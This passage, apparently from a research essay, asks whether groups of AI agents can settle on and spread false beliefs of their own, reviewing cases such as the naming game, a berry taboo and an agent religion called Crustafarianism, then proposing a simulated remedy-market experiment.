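| Shared letters in the naming game | No | Not tested | Only partly, since nobody chose the letter |
| Taboo on a harmless berry | No | Not tested | No, researchers wrote the rule |
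| Planted ideologies | In some cases | Yes, in some agents | No |
| Crustafarianism | Yes, if meant literally | Not shown | Not shown |
| Claude's spiritual talk | Unclear | Not shown | No |

None of these studies meets the standard. The experiments with planted ideologies show that agents can pass on an idea and act on it, and the naming game shows that a group can settle on something nobody suggested. But none of them shows a group settling on a false claim of its own, passing it on and acting on it.

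Crustafarianism would be easier to judge if researchers had the instructions that owners gave to the religion's first members and a record of the order in which agents read each other's posts. They could then check whether agents joined after reading about the religion or after a change in their own instructions. To test for belief, they could give members ordinary tasks in which the doctrine would recommend a bad choice.

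Language models cannot provide fully independent evidence, because human text shapes their priors. A cleaner experiment would use agents trained from scratch in a simulated world, like those in the berry study. The world could contain many remedies, each with a price, and agents could send each other simple signals about them. Once the agents had learned what share of remedies usually work, researchers would introduce a useless one, let the first agent test it thoroughly, and see whether later agents bought it based only on other agents' signals.

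The mathematics of iterated learning suggests that groups of agents should tend to end up paying for a useless remedy where 80% of remedies work, and to reject a good one where only 20% work, even if the first agent knew that it worked. If an experiment found that false beliefs varied with the agents' experience in this way, and weakened when agents could test the remedy themselves, those beliefs would be hard to explain as copied from humans.
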